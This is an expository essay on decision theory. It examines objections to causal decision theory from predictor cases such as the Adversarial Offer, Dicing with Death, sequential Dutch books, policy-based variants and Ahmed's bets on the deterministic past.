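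A predictor could also work without having seen you play. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes how someone could run Newcomb's problem today. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education or height, and finds out how often people in each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people are in a category where only 5 per cent one-box, and the rest are in a category where 55 per cent do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. These forecasts are right for 77 per cent of one-boxers and 77 per cent of two-boxers.

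Getting the data is the hard part, because people may not do what they say they would do. Neal's predictor has to trick a first batch of people into thinking they face a predictor with a proven record. Shafir and Tversky did something like this in 1992, when they told 40 people that a program from MIT, which did not actually exist, had analysed their earlier answers. They later found a simple rule based on those answers that would have been right for 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. As Neal says, these figures are probably too high, since Shafir and Tversky chose the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices.

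So a predictor could realistically be right 60 or 70 per cent of the time, at least in Newcomb's problem. However, Neal doubts that such methods would work when CDT gives unstable advice. He imagines someone with a button that switches her provisional choice, and a clock that will stop at a moment she can't foresee. Each time she settles on an option, the other looks better, so she presses the button again. Her final choice depends on the exact timing of her last few presses, so predicting it with even 80 per cent accuracy would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts.

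Neal discusses a different problem, in which people also bet on whether the predictor was right, but a buyer in the Adversarial Offer could vacillate in the same way. This would protect her if she kept it up until time ran out. Most people would get tired and pick a box, and the bot's record suggests that their picks would follow a pattern.

A buyer that is a deterministic computer program cannot rely on being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine one whose source code the seller knows, so she can run the code beforehand and see which box it buys. Anyone who thinks that a true follower of CDT must be unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which seems an odd conclusion about a rule for calculating expected values. Neal agrees that copying a digital agent and running the copy first would be easy. Nobody knows whether this could be done to a human being,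 because quantum physics rules out a perfect copy and a rougher one might not be good enough.

If you know that the seller has simulated you, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation, whose choice determines how the seller fills the boxes. Neal argues that even CDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the predictor works like this. But the argument doesn't make refusal a stable choice here. If you were sure that your counterpart would refuse, you would expect both boxes to be full if you were real and your choice to make no difference if you were the simulation, so buying would still look better.

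One could also accept that the sale is possible but deny that it matters, just as we wouldn't judge a car by how it performs underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this objection hard to answer but expect few decision theorists to like it. Newcomb's problem is the main example used to support CDT, and the Adversarial Offer is so similar that it would be strange to count one and ignore the other.

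### Tossing a coin

Now suppose you have a fair coin, and the seller can predict whether you will toss it but not how it will land. If you let the coin choose between the boxes, you will get a full one at least half the time. Your expected gain is then at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the seller loses money on average.

But CDT never gives you a reason to prefer tossing the coin. By your present credences, the value of tossing is the average of the values of the two boxes, so it can't exceed the value of the better box, and it equals that value only when you think the boxes are equally good. A buyer who settles ties alphabetically obeys CDT and still loses 25 cents each time. The tie may also be easy to remove. If the seller always puts an extra cent in box 1, it is no longer clear that you should be indifferent.

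The seller can also respond by leaving both boxes empty when she predicts that you will toss the coin. Anyone who tosses it, as predicted, then loses a dollar. But if you suspect that she predicted a toss, you will think that the boxes are probably empty, and you may refuse to buy. At these prices, we can be sure that a causal decision theorist will buy if their credence that the seller predicted a toss is below 1/3, but not otherwise.

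Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having the seller watch you. She fills the boxes according to her prediction of what you will buy, but empties them if she sees you using a coin to decide. Tossing the coin would now cause you to lose about a dollar, so CDT recommends against it. That leaves the original three options, so you buy a box and lose money on average.

This could seem like cheating, especially if you can randomise in your head and the seller has to read your mind to catch you. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that detecting randomisation is no less realistic than predicting a choice. That seems right if you toss a coin, but it is less obvious if you silently recite "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Still, the seller doesn't have to beat every possible buyer. A buyer who has no coin, or no inclination to use one, loses money by following CDT, and the fact that other buyers could randomise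 doesn't explain why CDT is right about her.

### Choosing only what you won't regret

Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you are sure you will make it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but no option is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer. If you are sure you will buy box 1, it is worth −$0.25 to you, while box 2 is worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. If you are sure you will refuse, both boxes are probably full, and each is worth at least $1.25.

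Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was a peculiarity of the cases, not a fault in CDT. Plommer says in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) that this view is little help to anyone who wants to know what to do.

Letting an unpredictable coin choose between the boxes would again help. This option is ratifiable, because if you are sure you will toss the coin, the boxes look equally good and both look better than nothing. But it fails too once the seller leaves the boxes empty for people she expects to toss coins. If you are sure you will toss, you would prefer to keep your dollar, and if you are sure you will keep your dollar, you would prefer to buy a box. You could escape only by hiding from the seller whether you would randomise at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that a defender who insists that you can do this may as well claim that predictors are impossible.

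Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that CDT uses the credences you had before you began to deliberate. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Wolfgang Schwarz instead prefers a version on which an option is rational only if it has the highest expected value at the time you choose it. On that version, neither buying a box nor refusing is rational, and you should remain undecided.

Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that you will buy box 1 and 20 per cent confident that you will buy box 2, and that whenever the seller is wrong, she has predicted the other box. Your credence that she predicted box 1 should then be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. That makes box 1 worth $0.05 and box 2 worth $0.95, which gives you reason to lean more towards box 2. You can keep adjusting until you are equally inclined to buy each box, when both are worth $0.50 and you have no reason to lean either way.

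You will eventually leave with or without a box. If the seller can't predict how your indecision will end, you have a 50% chance of picking the full box, and you gain 50 cents on average. Schwarz notes that you would then do better than an evidential decision theorist, who gains nothing.

A bet that seems fair can be a losing one if the seller can foresee the buyer's choice. Plommer gives an example of how this kind of reasoning fails. An animal shelter tosses a coin to decide whether to send you two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. You and a friend bet $100 on Tim's species. Betting on either "cat" or "dog" is fair. Your friend then suggests that you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, and argues that this is also fair because it is a mixture of two fair bets. But you are certain to lose $100, because Tom and Tim are the same species.

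Plommer argues that you can't value a mixture of bets by averaging their separate values if whatever selects the bet is correlated with the result. According to Plommer, Frank Arntzenius made this mistake when he proposed that causal decision theorists use mixed decisions in unstable cases. The same applies to the undecided buyer. Each box is worth $0.50 by her present credences, but if the seller is right 75 per cent of the time about which box she ends up with, her indecision is worth −$0.25.

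Schwarz accepts that there is no stable choice or stable state of indecision in that case. He thinks that refusing is still intuitively better than buying, although he could understand someone who said that the options are neither permitted nor forbidden. James Joyce's proposal, which Plommer tentatively prefers to Arntzenius's, allows you to pick any option that you still give some probability once your deliberation settles. This permits buying a box, even if the seller has foreseen which one you will pick.

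The profitable kind of indecision therefore arises in a different problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the seller predicts your final choice correctly three times in four, however you reach it. Under that stipulation, Schwarz's version of CDT doesn't recommend a bad purchase, but it doesn't recommend refusing either, so the judgement that refusing is better needs some other basis.

### Dicing with Death

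In Ahmed's 2014 case, Dicing with Death, you have met Death in Damascus as before, but a merchant offers to toss a coin for a small fee and let it decide where you go. Death may have predicted whether you would accept the offer, but he can't predict how the coin will land. The blog post *Dicing with death* explains that tossing it would reduce your chance of dying from about 1 to ½, so it seems obvious that you should pay.

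Let your life be worth 10 units and the fee d, and let q be your credence that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, your options have these values:

Go to Aleppo: 10q

Stay in Damascus: 10 × (1 − q)

Pay for the coin: 5 − d

Going to Aleppo is worth at least 5 if q is ½ or more, and staying is worth at least 5 if q is ½ or less, so one of the cities is always better than paying for the coin, however small the fee. Under EDT, if Death's predictions are 99 per cent accurate, each city is worth only 0.1, so you should pay any fee below 4.9 for the coin.

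With the seller's boxes, paying 10 cents for a coin toss would also turn an average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of 40 cents. A causal decision theorist would still decline, because she already expects one of the boxes to be worth at least 50 cents, so the coin only helps her if it is free.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) accepts Ahmed's calculation but defends CDT's advice. One of his arguments is that you could randomise without the merchant's help, either in your head or by tossing the penny you were going to pay him. If you can, it would be silly to buy a coin toss, and CDT is right to recommend against it. This is correct, but Ahmed can stipulate that the merchant has the only unpredictable coin.

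Lu then asks how Death could predict someone who can't use a coin. After deliberating, a causal decision theorist is equally inclined to go and to stay, so she can't predict her own choice. Death might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never been in this situation. Or he might simulate her reasoning, but Lu thinks this would only show him that she ends up undecided.

The argument about simulation doesn't establish that if she can't foresee her choice, nobody can. Something in her has to break the tie, and a detailed enough simulation would include it. A program that breaks ties between cities by picking the first alphabetically is easy to predict, whether or not it can predict itself. Lu's case is stronger against predictions from past behaviour, but predictors can also learn from how other people behave, as Neal's does.

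Lu also tries to explain away the feeling that you should pay by comparing two penalty kicks. In both, you face a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of penalties, and you have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar on your hand. In the first story, the goalkeeper watches your muscles and face as you kick. You should clearly use the gadget, and CDT implies the same, because it stops him from predicting your kick from your body. In the second, he chooses a side as soon as you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget now leaves you with a scar and no benefit, and that people misjudge Ahmed's case because they confuse it with the first story.

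It is not clear that the second story supports him. If the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of penalties with his eyes closed, players without the gadget score once in a hundred attempts, while players with it score half the time. A player who knew this would find it hard to justify not using the gadget. The story sounds convincing mostly because it is hard to believe that a goalkeeper could save so many penalties with his eyes closed.

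Lu concedes that causal decision theorists do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and they can't randomise for free. He says they were given bad options, as in Newcomb's problem. But everybody who meets Death has one safe city and one deadly one, including the people who pay for the coin, so it is hard to see how the causal decision theorists' options were worse.

Levinstein and Soares draw the opposite lesson from Ahmed's case. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they argue that CDT leaves out some of what depends on your choice. They propose functional decision theory, which also takes into account how a predictor's forecast depends on your decision procedure. Like EDT, it recommends refusing both of the seller's boxes.

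### Judging by the worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer take one repair to CDT more seriously. The argument that one of the boxes is worth at least 50 cents requires you to have a single credence for each of the seller's possible predictions. You could instead keep a set of probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is probably empty, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it.

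Suppose that your probability for money in each box ranges from ¼ to ¾. Buying either box is worth ¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 at worst. Refusing is worth $0 on every distribution, so you refuse. You would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing on every distribution, so its worst case is also $1,000 better. A causal decision theorist would want both results.

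The rule also explains why a coin is worth having. On every distribution, the probabilities of money in the two boxes add up to at least 1, so letting an unpredictable coin choose the box is worth at least $0.50. By the same rule, you would buy the coin from Ahmed's merchant. If you can't rule out, for each city, that Death is almost certainly there, then going to either one is worth close to 0 at worst, while the coin is worth 5 − d.

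One drawback is that the result depends on how wide the set is. If your probability for money in each box ranged only from 0.45 to 0.55, you would expect to gain at least $0.35 by buying, so you would buy and lose money as before. The set protects you from this seller only if it includes a probability below 1/3 for each box. The other drawback is that CDT by itself doesn't require the set to include probabilities that low.

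The other drawback is that the rule makes you turn down both of two bets even though at least one is sure to win. Some philosophers hold that a rational person should always accept one of a pair of complementary bets, but Seamus Bradley argues that people with imprecise probabilities don't have to. The Adversarial Offer gives Bradley some support, since anyone who accepts one of the two bets loses money on average.

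Infra-Bayesianism is a more elaborate theory that also judges options by their worst case. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a simple computer agent based on this theory. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability of one-boxing, and a predictor with an accuracy between 0.5 and 1 read that probability and made a forecast. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the accuracy is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it.

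Aryal and colleagues' agent one-boxed because the model it was given lets the forecast depend on the agent's policy. They told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no range of possibilities to be pessimistic about. The result therefore doesn't show that judging by the worst case makes an agent one-box. A causal decision theorist who merely replaced her credences with a set of distributions would still two-box. They report that their approach also performs optimally in Death in Damascus, but they give no figures, and they didn't test the Adversarial Offer.

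In another experiment, they measured how much pessimism can reduce an agent's winnings. The agent repeatedly chose between two options that paid 1 unit with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better option also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 units. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent typically fell 9.6 units short of the best possible policy, compared with 609.6 for an ordinary agent that wrongly thought only 1 per cent were risky. When only 1 per cent were risky, the ordinary agent typically fell short by 0.4 units and the worst-case agent by 39.6.

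## Sequences of offers that produce a sure loss

A buyer who follows CDT loses 25 cents on average in the Adversarial Offer, but she can dispute that this figure matters, because it is the purchase's expected value according to EDT, not CDT. The theories disagree about which expected value should guide her, so an opponent who says she should expect to lose money may seem to assume that EDT is right.

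This defence is limited, because over a long series of purchases she really would lose an average of about 25 cents per purchase. But she has no such defence if she loses money however the seller filled the boxes, since nobody needs probabilities to work out that she loses. This is why Oesterheld and Conitzer think a Dutch book is more convincing than an expected loss.

If the seller were infallible, her original offer would already be a Dutch book, because every box she sold would be empty. A seller who is right three times in four needs to give the buyer an extra choice to guarantee a loss. She could let the buyer return the box for a small fee. The buyer would pay it, because after the purchase the buyer thinks the box is probably empty. But a buyer who knew about the return option beforehand would foresee losing the fee and wouldn't buy the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the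 extra choice before the sale.

### Paying to avoid Tuesday's boxes

In Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction and fills the boxes on Sunday, and she is due to make you her offer on Tuesday. On Monday, she says she will cancel Tuesday's offer if you pay her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether you will pay. You know all the rules, but you can't commit on Monday to what you will do on Tuesday.

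You could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But if you follow CDT, you know on Monday that you will buy a box on Tuesday, even if you don't yet know which one. Whichever it is, it will probably be empty:

Keep Tuesday's appointment: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Pay to cancel it: −$0.20

So you pay, and you are certain to lose 20 cents that you could have kept.

If you follow CDT, the boxes look worse on Monday than on Tuesday because on Monday you account for what buying a box would reveal about its contents. Your purchase is still a future event that you can predict but not control, so you treat it like any other uncertain event, including its correlation with the seller's forecast. You therefore value Tuesday's sale exactly as an outside observer would. On Tuesday, when you decide whether to buy, you ignore that correlation.

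| Theory you follow on Monday | Theory you follow on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | You pay $0.20 |
| EDT | CDT | You pay $0.20 |
| CDT | EDT | You refuse both offers and lose nothing |
| EDT | EDT | You refuse both offers and lose nothing |

As the table shows, the loss depends entirely on using CDT on Tuesday. An evidential decision theorist who expected to become a causal decision theorist overnight would also pay to cancel. The seller would prefer that you didn't cancel, since she makes 25 cents on average from selling you a box and only 20 from a cancellation.

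Schwarz agrees that it is fine to pay if you know you are inclined to make a stupid purchase, but he denies that CDT, properly formulated, recommends the purchase. If you stay undecided on Tuesday, as his version advises, and the seller can't foresee the outcome, you have no reason to pay on Monday.

The sure loss is 5 cents smaller than the average loss it replaces, and it comes from the same bad purchase, so it isn't an entirely separate objection to CDT. But it shows that on Monday the buyer agrees with CDT's critics that the purchase is bad, and will pay to prevent it. This is an example of dynamic inconsistency, in which a theory's advice about a later choice changes between the time you plan the choice and the time you make it, even though you still want the same things.

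In an earlier case by Arif Ahmed, called Psycho Insurance, the extra offer comes last. You may press a button, which costs you $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that you would press it and pays you $1 if she forecast that you wouldn't. You can then bet on her accuracy, winning $0.50 if her forecast was right and losing $1.50 if it was wrong. You trust her, so you will take the bet whether or not you pressed. If you press and then bet, you lose 50 cents whether she foresaw it (−$1 + $0.50) or not ($1 − $1.50). Let q be your credence that she forecast pressing. Not pressing and then betting is worth 0.5 − 2q dollars, which is below −$0.50 when q is above ½, so CDT then recommends pressing, and you lose 50 cents.

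Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that your credence needn't stay above ½ as you deliberate. If you settle on leaving the button alone, you will become confident that the predictor foresaw this and expect to gain 50 cents. Pressing also seems ratifiable, but Schwarz favours a version of CDT that requires you to choose the best ratifiable option, which avoids the loss. This rule doesn't help with the seller's boxes, because none of your options on Tuesday is ratifiable.

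### Paying to swap boxes

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes a sequence in which causal decision theorists pay to undo whatever they have just done. There are three boxes, and you may have one of them. A predictor has forecast which box you will end up with, and has filled them as follows, where −$100 is a bill that you must pay:

| Forecast | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You end up with A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
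| You end up with B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| You end up with C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, and each of the two possible mistakes has a 10 per cent chance. You tell an assistant which box you want. Before fetching it, the assistant offers to change your choice from A to B, B to C, or C to A for a fee of $60. This is your last chance to change your mind. Schwarz calls the case Utility Cycle With Switching.

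Suppose you asked for A, and let a be your credence that you will keep it. Box C is no longer available, so your credence that you will swap is 1 − a. Your credence that the predictor forecast A is then 0.1 + 0.7a, your credence that she forecast B is 0.8 − 0.7a, and your credence that she forecast C is 0.1. Under CDT:

Keep A: $100 × 0.1 − $100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) = 70a − 70 dollars

Swap for B: $100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − $100 × 0.1 − $60 = 70a − 60 dollars

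Swapping is $10 better whatever the value of a. If you are sure that you will keep A, the predictor probably foresaw that and put $100 in B, and if you are sure that you will swap, she probably put the bill in A. The same reasoning applies if you asked for B or C, so CDT recommends paying the $60 whichever box you chose. Knowing about the assistant's offer in advance doesn't help, because you would accept it whatever you chose first.

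After swapping, you have an 80 per cent chance of an empty box, a 10 per cent chance of gaining $100 and a 10 per cent chance of owing $100. These average out to $0, and swapping costs $60, so you lose $60 on average. Under EDT, each box is worth $0, so you keep the first box and break even on average.

Unlike the buyer who pays to opt out, you will finish $40 ahead one time in ten, and Schwarz notes that the $60 loss is guaranteed only if the predictor is infallible. But you are certain to waste $60, because if you end up with B, you could have asked for B in the first place and refused to swap. Every sequence of choices that CDT allows is therefore dominated by another sequence. This is awkward for CDT, because its best-known argument for two-boxing is that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

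Gallow shows that a causal decision theorist would pay to have her options presented in a different order. Suppose she must first accept or decline A, and if she declines, she then chooses between B and C. She knows that she would choose C over B, and she prefers A to C, so she accepts A. If B comes first, she knows that she would end up with A if she declined B, and she prefers B to A, so she accepts B. She will pay $60 for the second order, because B looks $70 better to her than A. But in the first order, she could have had B for free by declining A and then choosing B.

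### Successive selves

Gallow defends CDT's advice about each pair of boxes and accepts the losses that follow from it. He compares these losses to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture may each have good reason to add another animal, although together they will ruin the grass. In Gallow's view, a person's successive selves are like the herders. The self who chooses a box can't bind the self who hears the assistant's offer, so two rational choices add up to a bad result that someone who could bind her future self would avoid.

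Schwarz doubts the comparison because a tragedy of the commons can't arise between people who care only about the total good of their community. A herder who cared about everyone's animals equally would not add another animal if it harmed the other herders more than it helped him. Your two selves are like that herder, since each wants only to maximise your total winnings.

This objection seems right, and it applies equally to the buyer who pays to opt out. On Monday and Tuesday she wants the same money and knows the same facts about the boxes. She changes her mind because CDT has her ignore, when she chooses, evidence that she took into account the day before. Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, thinks CDT goes wrong here by giving people a special perspective on their own acts, from which they overlook connections that any observer can see.

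Causal decision theorists can reply that you do have a special relation to your present act, because it is the only one you control. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, gives this reply to another of Ahmed's cases, Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, you must bet on the forecast. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75, and if you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. On Schwarz's version of CDT, you should take one box and then bet that the forecast was right, which leaves you with $125 if it was and −$75 if it wasn't. Taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong would have left you with $50 more, whichever forecast the predictor made.

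Ahmed argues that two-boxers can't ignore this. Two-boxers hold that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off, and Ahmed thinks whatever supports that principle for single acts should also support it for sequences of acts. Schwarz answers that the principle is about making the most of your present situation, and you can't make your later choices now. Similarly, two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma may know that they would both be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

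Schwarz's answer explains how a follower of CDT can accept dominance for single acts and reject it for sequences. It explains less satisfactorily why you should need to work around your later self as you would a stranger, when that self shares your aims and information.

There is also a dispute about whether Gallow's case treats everyone fairly. Gallow thinks that causal decision theorists can't blame their losses on worse boxes, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, since someone who refused to swap would do better with exactly the same money in the same places. Schwarz thinks the set-up does disfavour causal decision theorists, though less obviously. If the predictor is infallible, people face these situations when the assistant makes the offer:

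| | Box you asked for | Next box | Result if you keep yours | Result if you swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You follow CDT | −$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$60 |
| You follow EDT | $0 | $100 | $0 | $40 |

Swapping is $40 better in both rows, so evidential decision theorists give up $40 each time. They come out ahead only because the predictor puts nothing worse than $0 in the first box of someone she expects to keep it.

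Schwarz concedes that causal decision theorists don't have worse options at the start, when everyone can choose between boxes containing $0, $100 and −$100. His complaint is plausible for the assistant's offer, but it doesn't apply to the opt-out case, where refusing both offers leaves you with what you had, no matter how the seller filled the boxes.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

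Causal decision theorists can also point out that EDT's advice changes over time. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gibbard and Harper first proposed, both boxes are transparent. Once you see what they contain, your choice gives you no more evidence about the contents, so under EDT you should take both and collect the extra $1,000. A predictor who foresees this will usually leave the million out.

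Before you look, EDT recommends committing to take only one box, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, the values are the same as in the ordinary problem, so you should pay up to $799,000 to bind yourself. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes came to agree that they should take one box even when both were transparent. They weren't following EDT, because they argued that committing to one-boxing makes the million likely.

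CDT's advice also changes over time in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines you, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment affects the forecast. After the examination, CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an evidential decision theorist would be a hypocrite to object to this, but they think the buyer's change of mind between Monday and Tuesday is worse. In Newcomb's problem, the examination ends your influence over the opaque box, and in the transparent version, looking at the boxes ends the evidential connection between your choice and their contents. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller filled the boxes on Sunday and you learn nothing new about them. Also unlike in those cases, you pay the seller for something you could have had for free.

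Although CDT's inconsistency is worse in this case, EDT is vulnerable to sure losses in others. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer constructs a sure loss for evidential decision theorists who wake without knowing what day it is. They accept the bets even when they fully understand the bookmaker's scheme, which he takes as a sign of irrationality. The buyer who pays on Monday shows the same sign. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind the charges of dynamic inconsistency against CDT and EDT create similar trouble for every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

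### Following the plan you would have made

Gallow notes that either theory could avoid these objections by requiring people to form the best plan at the start and then stick to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal theory of this kind, which they call policy-CDT. Under this theory, you follow the policy on Tuesday that you would have committed to on Monday if you could have.

The opt-out case has four policies: pay the fee, buy box 1, buy box 2, or buy nothing. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying the fee, whatever the seller predicted, so policy-CDT never recommends paying the fee.

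Policy-CDT recommends planning to buy a box. It judges policies by their effects from Monday onwards, and the seller has already filled the boxes by then, so the argument that one of them is worth at least 50 cents more than its price still applies. Following this plan loses 25 cents on average, which is 5 cents worse than paying the fee. In the original Adversarial Offer, where you make only one decision, policy-CDT gives the same advice as CDT. UDT refuses both offers because it takes into account how the forecast varies with the policy.

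Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove a related result in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. In their model of agents that act repeatedly, a causal agent assigns the same values whether it considers an intervention on its next act or on its whole future policy, because the later interventions provide no extra evidence. Evaluating whole plans therefore doesn't by itself change CDT's advice, and policy-CDT differs from CDT only when the agent keeps to a plan it would no longer choose.

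*A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus, 2022) also proposes a version of CDT that removes what Rothfus calls an awkward discrepancy between how causal decision theorists value present and future acts.

A plan-based theory's advice can depend on when the planning starts. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that on Thursday you decide whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor examines you, and on Saturday you face Newcomb's problem. If policy-CDT means following the plan you would have committed to before your first decision, it tells you to one-box, because a commitment made before Friday would have influenced the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, your first decision comes after the examination, so policy-CDT tells you to two-box.

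The buyer would also avoid the sure loss if she had to make even a trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, on Saturday, the day before the seller makes her prediction. A commitment made then could influence how the seller fills the boxes, so planning to buy a box would be worth −$0.25 and planning to buy nothing would be worth $0. Under policy-CDT, she would therefore refuse both offers.

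It is hard to believe that a peppermint could make this difference. One could remove the arbitrariness by always starting the plan before any prediction, but then policy-CDT would recommend one-boxing in ordinary Newcomb's problem, which most causal decision theorists want to avoid.

Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a further difficulty by giving Monday's decision to the buyer's wife. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep her husband away from the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear how policy-CDT should apply here. If each spouse has a separate plan, he will still buy a box on Tuesday, so she still has reason to pay. If they share one, policy-CDT needs a criterion for when two people's decisions belong to the same plan.

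## Bets on the past causes of one's own choice

In the earlier examples, anyone who wins money from causal decision theorists must be good at predicting them, and a defender of causal decision theory (CDT) can doubt that anybody is. Arif Ahmed's bet on the past works without a predictor. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature already settle what you will do, so someone can offer you a bet on them instead of on the contents of a box.

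### A choice between losing a dollar and winning one

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a choice between two bets on a proposition P, in which you must take one. P is the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that you now take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

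Ahmed has you raise your hand to take Bet 1 and lower it to take Bet 2, so that P does not refer to itself. Strictly, P is the proposition that the laws of nature and the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, determine that you lower your hand.

The case assumes soft determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do and that you nevertheless act freely. Ahmed needs only a weak kind of freedom, enough for advice from a decision theory to make sense. The case also assumes that you believe soft determinism and trust the person offering the bets.

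If your credence in P is p, the bets have these values under CDT:

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars

Bet 2: p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars

Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so it is $9 better whatever p is. Nothing you do now can affect what the world was like 10 million years ago, so CDT recommends Bet 1.

But if you take Bet 1, then the past and the laws determined that you would, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1. You can work this out before you choose, so EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and recommends Bet 2. UDT also recommends Bet 2, provided its probabilities for each policy reflect that P is true exactly when you take Bet 2.

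The seller in the Adversarial Offer made 25 cents on average and had to add an extra choice to guarantee a profit. Here, a bookmaker could collect a dollar from any causal decision theorist each time they agreed to play, without knowing anything about them or about physics.

### Holding the past fixed

CDT's advice depends on what *would* happen if you took each bet. Suppose you are going to take Bet 2, so P is true. What would happen if you took Bet 1 instead?

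David Lewis answers such questions by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which you take Bet 1. These worlds match ours until shortly before your choice. Then a small "miracle" occurs, such as the firing of a neuron that doesn't fire in our world, and you raise your hand. Everything afterwards follows our laws again.

The distant past is the same in those worlds as in ours, and P is about that past and the laws of *our* world. So P is still true there, despite the miracle, and you win $10. If you are going to take Bet 1, P is false, and by the same reasoning you would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2, so Bet 1 looks better either way.

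The $10 win and the $10 loss occur only in worlds where something has broken our laws. Ahmed uses this to describe the choice differently:

| | The laws hold | Something breaks the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Taking Bet 1 now looks like betting a dollar, at odds of ten to one, that the laws of nature will be violated in the next few minutes, although you are certain they won't be. Ahmed presents this as a way to make the mistake vivid and doesn't claim it is a separate argument. That seems right, since a causal decision theorist will say that whether a miracle would occur depends on which bet you take, so these are the wrong columns to use.

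One could reply that two of the four payoffs can never occur. Without them, you are choosing between losing a dollar and winning one, and even under CDT you should take the win. Ahmed answers that a causal decision theorist can't ignore them, because CDT concerns what would happen if you did things that you may be certain not to do. Several of the replies below dispute this.

Ahmed's bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, in which two-boxers also expect to do worse than one-boxers. Ahmed thinks his case is harder to dismiss, because many thoughtful people would take both boxes, whereas everyone he asked about the bets, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. The poll was informal, but Ahmed has another good reason, which is that hardly anyone believes in infallible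 predictors, while plenty of sensible people believe in soft determinism.

A causal decision theorist could give up soft determinism instead. Ahmed replies with a version in which the laws are a matter of chance. A proposition Q about the distant past has a probability of 20 per cent if you take Bet 1 and 80 per cent if you take Bet 2. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, and Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is $2 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it, but the average results are:

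Bet 1: 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20

Bet 2: 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20

This version is weaker because the loss is no longer certain. A causal decision theorist can object, as in the Adversarial Offer, that these averages are EDT's way of valuing the bets.

### Elga's challenge

Bets on the laws themselves are also a problem for CDT. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) describes a scientist who is almost certain that some deterministic laws, L, are true. She must end a paper by endorsing or denying L, and all she wants is to be right.

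She should obviously endorse L, but CDT combined with Lewis's account permits her to deny it, however confident she is that it is true. Suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. If she had denied it, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose L is true and she is going to deny it. If she had endorsed it, L would have been false by the same reasoning, so she would have been wrong either way. Denying L is therefore at least as good as endorsing it when L is true, and it is also at least as good when L is false.

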